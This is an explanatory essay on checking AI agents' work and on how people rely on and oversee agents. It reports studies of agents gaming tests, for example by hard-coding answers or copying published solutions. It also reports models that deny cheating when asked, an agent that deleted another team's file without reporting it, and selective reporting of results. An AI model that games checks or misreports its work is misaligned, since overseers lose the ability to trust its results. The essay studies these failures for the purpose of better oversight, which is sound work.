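For some software, an agent can deliver a formal proof along with the work. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to writing such proofs because a small, trusted program checks every step. Hallucinations don't matter, in Kleppmann's view, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the agent will have to try again. The trustor then doesn't need to know anything about the agent's ability.

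Checking work by computer can also take far less human effort than having people check it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) says that Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote a 13-million-line version in 11 days. A computer checks those lines, so people can rely on them without reading them.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) applies the approach to 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. The researchers, working with the company Theorem, started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any makes it crash. They turned each test into a statement about every permitted input. Claude then proved the statement for the compiled program, and the proof checker Rocq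 verified the proof. Claude also found bugs that had escaped detection for years.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points into the libraries, for any input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. The proofs assume that the program does one thing at a time, has a fixed amount of memory, and runs on a processor and operating system that behave as the model describes.

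A proof that software won't crash also doesn't show that it does the right thing. A photo library that turned every picture upside down could satisfy such a proof. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers faults like this, where software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave but rarely triggers the failures that automatic tools detect. To rule out these faults, someone has to write the rules down. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that writing them has become the hard part as proofs become easier to produce.

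Even when a program has been proved correct, bugs can remain in code the proof doesn't cover. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes how ten agents wrote a version of zlib, a standard data-compression tool, and proved it correct in the language Lean. According to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the program's own code but revealed two bugs outside the part the proofs covered, including one in the supporting software the program needs to run.

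These proofs also cover only the finished program, so a proof would still be valid even if the agent had deleted another team's files while writing the program.

### When a passed test isn't the finished task

Most work comes with a few tests instead of a proof, and an agent can pass a test without doing the task. Suppose a function should add up a customer's bill, and the tests use three bills that total $12, $40 and $95. An agent could pass every test by writing a function that simply returns the right total for each of those three bills, but the function wouldn't work for other bills.

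Researchers call this reward hacking, or just cheating. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, tracks how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent had to free up storage space, and a check of the free space would have shown that it succeeded, but it had deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

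The lowest of these rates is less reassuring over many tasks than for one. If an agent had a 0.8% chance of cheating on each of 100 tasks, the chance that it would cheat at least once would be about 55%. A firm's work may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios, so the firm can't assume that its agents would cheat at the same rate.

Cheating can account for a large share of apparent successes. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that some involved cheating, for example by searching the internet for a published solution. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating, so more than a third of the passes were not evidence of skill.

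The strictest instructions not to cheat cut the models' rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated is also unreliable. The UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

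Selective reporting can also mislead, and it is less obvious than the false claims of completion that Mittal and colleagues found. Suppose an agent tries twenty ways to speed up a program and reports only the fastest result. The timing may be accurate, but the best of twenty results is partly luck, so it will tend to exaggerate the improvement. A manager would have to rerun the fastest version to find out how much of the gain is real.

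Keeping some tests secret would catch the function that handles only three bills, since an agent can't memorise answers it has never seen. But *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that secret tests added very little to the detection of cheating on programming problems, while a language model that judged the agent's work was highly effective in clear cases. When the stakes are high, a person still needs to review the borderline cases.

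Catching a cheat may not stop it from spreading in a team where agents can see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% went on to cheat. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% did. A team should therefore remove rejected cheats from its shared records instead of just labeling them.

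A correct result can also be weak evidence about the next task. Pan and colleagues count a right answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure. That is the right standard for anyone who plans to use the agent again, because unsound reasoning may produce a wrong answer next time. It seems too strict for someone who needs only this answer and has verified it independently.

An honest agent can pass fair tests and still not deliver what the person wanted. Suppose a shop's checkout page times out after ten seconds, and the programmer asks an agent to get rid of the error message. The agent raises the time limit to sixty seconds. The message disappears and every test passes, but customers now wait up to a minute to pay.

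## Justified reliance: whether people act on the checks

A correct check helps a team only if its members use it. If an app shows that a vehicle's battery is flat and a customer books the vehicle without looking, the customer's groceries will be as late as if nobody had checked. A programmer can also waste a check in the opposite way, by rewriting a fix that thorough tests have shown to work.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes appropriate reliance as relying on an AI system when it is correct and more capable than the person, and overriding it when it is wrong or less capable. If we set aside how well the person would do, there are four combinations, because the system can be correct or wrong and the person can rely on it or override it.

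| | The agent would succeed | The agent would fail |
|---|---|---|
| The person relies on it | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| The person doesn't rely on it | Under-reliance | Appropriate caution |

These labels depend on how the task turns out, so they can be misleading about a single decision. If 95 of every 100 fully charged vehicles arrive on time, a customer who checks the charge and books one has good reason to rely on it, even if it is one of the five that don't. Researchers therefore need to see many decisions to tell whether someone judges agents poorly or was just unlucky.

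### How an average can mislead

Suppose a coding agent produces 100 fixes, of which 70 work, and three programmers each accept 70 of them.

| How the programmer chooses | Good fixes accepted | Bad fixes accepted | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every mistake | 70 | 0 | 100 |
| Picks at random | 49 | 21 | 58 |
| Picks the tidiest code, when the bad fixes look tidiest | 40 | 30 | 40 |

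All three programmers accept 70% of the fixes, and 70% of the fixes work, so on average each seems to trust the agent the right amount. A programmer who accepted all 100 would seem to trust it too much, but would make 70 correct decisions, more than the one who picks at random. Discrimination therefore matters as much for people's trust as for an agent's confidence, and researchers can measure it only by comparing each decision with its result.

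### Following a robot through smoke

Akintunde and colleagues' evidence that people over-trust machines comes from an experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech, reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the volunteers were mostly college students and didn't know the experiment's real purpose. A hidden researcher steered a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which each volunteer followed to a meeting room. For some, the robot went into the wrong room and drove in circles on the way.

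The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, not to the marked door they had come in by. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, including the 13 who had just watched it lose its way. For those 13, the same calculation as for test runs gives 95% confidence that at least 79% of similar people would also follow it.

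Another 16 people took part in smaller trials of other failures, such as a robot that broke down before the alarm or pointed to a dark room. R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) gives Robinette's totals for all 42 volunteers: 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. That means 11 of the 16 followed it.

Following the robot wasn't clearly a mistake in the main experiment. The familiar way out led through smoke, and a robot that takes a wrong turn on the way to a meeting room may still be able to guide people to an exit. The researchers suggested that, under time pressure, people may have treated the robot as an authority figure. The dark room is better evidence of over-trust, because most of the people the robot directed there didn't leave by the safe route they already knew. However, very few people faced that choice.

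In calmer conditions, people do become less willing to rely on a robot after it fails. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), online volunteers had to find their way out of two virtual mazes and chose before each one whether to use a robot guide. When the robot guided them badly, their stated trust fell by 53%, and people who reported less trust were much less likely to use it again.

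*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a later experiment in a virtual emergency that varied both the robot's record and what other people were doing. The table shows the share of participants who followed the robots.

| What the participant had seen | One robot leads all the way | Several robots point the way |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
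| An earlier mistake | 60% | 19% |
| A crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Both | Under 12% | 3% |

When one robot led, an earlier mistake lowered the share by 15 percentage points, and a crowd lowered it by 30. People considered the robot's record but gave more weight to what everyone else was doing.

It is hard to know which of these results would hold in a real fire. Wagner points out that people in an experiment know they are in one, and that physical attempts to confirm the simulations have had mixed results. In one physical experiment, 12 of 14 people followed a robot to an unfamiliar exit (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023, *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*). The robot hadn't malfunctioned beforehand, so this supports the finding that people will follow a robot in an emergency, but doesn't test whether they will ignore its failures.

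### Telling operators what the robot expects

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested whether a robot's forecast of its own performance helps people more than their memories of its mistakes. Each of 155 online volunteers had to get a simulated robot across a grid, and could switch at any time between driving it by hand and letting it drive itself. The map showed only obstacles near the robot and places it had already explored. Falling into a crater ended the task.

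On some tasks, the volunteers first saw the robot's confidence, reported on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". For some volunteers, this report came from 100 simulated trips, while for others the program picked one at random to imitate a robot that is poor at judging itself.

Volunteers earned bonus pay for points. They began each task with five, and lost all five if the robot failed, three if they gave up, and a tenth of a point for each move they made by hand. Letting the robot drive itself with a probability p of success earned 5p points on average, and giving up left two, so giving up was better only if the robot's chance of success was below 40%. Driving 30 squares by hand also left two points, so volunteers had good reason to let a capable robot do the work.

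Accurate reports led to significantly fewer failures than no reports, although the effect was fairly small. Volunteers also gave up more often. Giving up saved two points on a trip that would have failed, but it was under-reliance if the trip would have succeeded.

To measure reliance, Conlon and colleagues compared the moves each side made:

control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves) / total moves

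If the robot makes 24 moves and the person makes 6, the result is (24 − 6)/30 = 0.6. Volunteers took over much more of the driving when the robot's confidence was "bad" or "very bad". Their answers to a trust questionnaire hardly changed, so a researcher using only the questionnaire would have missed most of the effect.

However, the volunteers tended to follow the reports even when the reports were random. They did tasks in groups of four, which gave them little chance to discover that a report was worthless. A confidence score can therefore change what people do without improving their decisions. This is a serious problem for LLM agents, because many of them predict barely better than chance which of their own tasks will succeed.

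### Plans that look right

In a study by He and colleagues, 248 online volunteers supervised an LLM agent that first writes a plan and then carries it out. The volunteers worked on six everyday tasks in a simulation and earned a small bonus for each good plan and correct result. The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent's plan was correct and three for which it was flawed. Some volunteers could edit the plan, some could correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

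The researchers asked the volunteers whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The table shows how the group that could not change anything answered, and how often the agent then completed the task correctly.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Paying a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Booking a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
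| Setting alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Booking flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

Trust stayed between 79% and 94%, while the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%. On average, people in the two groups that couldn't edit the plans trusted flawed plans about as often as correct ones, about 87% of the time. He and colleagues suggest that the flawed plans misled people because they were clearly laid out and covered most of what the task required.

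The volunteers judged somewhat better than their scores imply, because He and colleagues counted trust in any flawed plan as a mistake, even though the flawed plan for the credit card bill led to a correct result 78% of the time. The currency task is much stronger evidence of misplaced trust. Its plan put both exchanges into one step, and because the agent could take only one action per step, it always left one out.

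The Japan trip shows that even a correct plan doesn't justify trusting the result. The agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and after it had finished, only 37% of the group correctly judged whether the result was right.

Letting people take part didn't make their trust more accurate. It had mixed effects on the results:

- Editing raised success on the currency task from 0% to between 10% and 13%, because a few people noticed the problem and split the step in two.
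- Editing also damaged good plans. Success at setting alarms fell from 95% to 75% among people who could edit the plan but not correct the actions.
- Correcting individual actions raised success on the Japan trip from 6% to 23%.

Taking part also made the work more demanding and left people less confident. The agent used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so the success rates are out of date. But a better model could write more convincing plans, so its remaining mistakes might be no easier to spot.

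### Inspecting the work

People might judge finished work better than plans, because they can test it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 participants Python programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that an automatic check caught, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed the check.

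Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it. Looking at the code for longer would not necessarily have helped, because they also needed to choose a test on which the faulty code would behave differently from correct code.

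The researchers had also interviewed 12 regular users of AI about when they stop checking. They checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, and after a run of good results. One became careful again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. It makes sense to check trivial work less, but people who wait for an obvious failure before looking closely will miss failures that are harder to notice.

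Checking also takes time. Suppose a programmer could repair a fault in 40 minutes but gives it to an agent that succeeds 80% of the time. If a 15-minute review catches every bad fix, the programmer spends an average of 15 + 0.2 × 40 = 23 minutes. Using the agent saves time only if the review takes less than 0.8 × 40 = 32 minutes. A two-minute glance would seem to save much more time, mostly because it would let bad fixes through.

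In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to make reviews faster. They worked with Magentic-UI, whose agent uses a web browser and records its steps in a long log. They first compared three kinds of summary by asking 12 participants to judge whether the agent's answers were correct. Participants found the most errors with a summary organised around the task's requirements and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's steps.

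The researchers then built an interface that listed those requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on 12 people. The participants found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed. A test this small could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. When participants missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. Those who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

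Explanations can also persuade people without informing them. In a simulated evacuation, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that a robot's explanations made people more likely to follow it away from a crowd, even when the explanations contained no useful information. Designers should therefore test whether an explanation helps people reject bad advice, not just whether it makes them more willing to take advice.

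### Volunteers and professionals

Most of this evidence comes from volunteers. The evacuation experiments used mainly students and online participants. Conlon and colleagues recruited their participants online, as did He and colleagues. Most participants used an unfamiliar system for less than an hour, and nobody would hold them responsible if it failed. Their behaviour is a reasonable guide to how the public might use a new assistant, but a much weaker guide to how a trained dispatcher or a firm's own programmers would behave.

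There is less evidence about professionals. Before testing their summaries, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI. All were familiar with AI agents, though not with this one. Together with the agent, they got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong:

- one of nine attempts to order a pizza
- five of ten attempts to collect recipes from a website
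- ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes

Knowing about AI agents wasn't enough to prevent mistakes. But these employees weren't trained to review this kind of work, and they were doing three tasks at once, so the result may not apply to specialists checking work in their own field.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) examines how software developers supervise agents in their jobs. They reviewed an agent's work after it finished and rarely watched it in progress. For these reviews they used tools that highlight changed lines, several layers of tests, and sometimes another language model as a judge. Many gave agents small tasks, for which a quick look was often enough. On longer tasks, developers who only looked quickly missed subtle errors. The study doesn't measure how many mistakes developers catch.

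Professionals could be better or worse than volunteers at catching an agent's faults. They know where to look and face the consequences of missing a fault, but they see the agent succeed day after day, which the interviewees said made them check less. An employer can test its reviewers by planting faults in some of an agent's work before they review it. If they catch 45 of 50 planted faults, they probably catch most real faults of the same kind, but they may miss kinds that nobody thought to plant.

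### Work beyond the reviewer's skill

Even a careful reviewer may not know enough to judge the work. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to repair an online checkout. The owner can place a test order to check that the payment goes through, but can't tell whether the new code leaves customers' card numbers exposed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs doesn't reliably catch agents' errors, and that people should supervise agents while they work. That could help a programmer stop a harmful command in time, but the shop owner wouldn't understand the commands.

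The objection doesn't apply to every difficult task, because people can often check a result they couldn't have produced, such as an opened safe. The problem is faults that don't show in the result, and there are three main ways to deal with them.

*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that tests may not suit the user's expertise, and that agents should produce evidence the user can understand. For example, an agent that processes sales data might supply a short note on how it handled missing figures, which a shop owner could judge without reading code. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) aims to point people to the decisions that most need checking. Its test cases include work in which an agent leaves out a requirement or replaces something with a subtly different version.

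This helps when the reviewer would recognise the mistake if someone pointed it out. It helps much less if the agent leaves the mistake out of its evidence, or if the reviewer can't understand the decision at all. The more confident errors in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiment also suggest that people may trust well-organised evidence too much.

A second reviewer needs different skills from the first. Suppose half of the agent's mistakes show up in a test order and the other half are hidden in the code. Two shop owners who each place a perfect test order will catch only the first half, while an owner and a security specialist could catch nearly all of them. The owner then has to trust the specialist, but can ask for qualifications and references, and can hire the same specialist for later jobs. An AI reviewer is cheaper, but may miss the same mistakes as the first agent.

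**A narrower task.** The owner can choose to delegate only work they can check. This is the most dependable of the three, but it rules out some of the jobs where an agent would help most, which are those people can't do themselves. The owner can often keep part of the benefit by moving the risky part out of the agent's reach. For example, if an established payment company handles the card details on its own site, the agent can redesign the rest of the checkout without access to card numbers.
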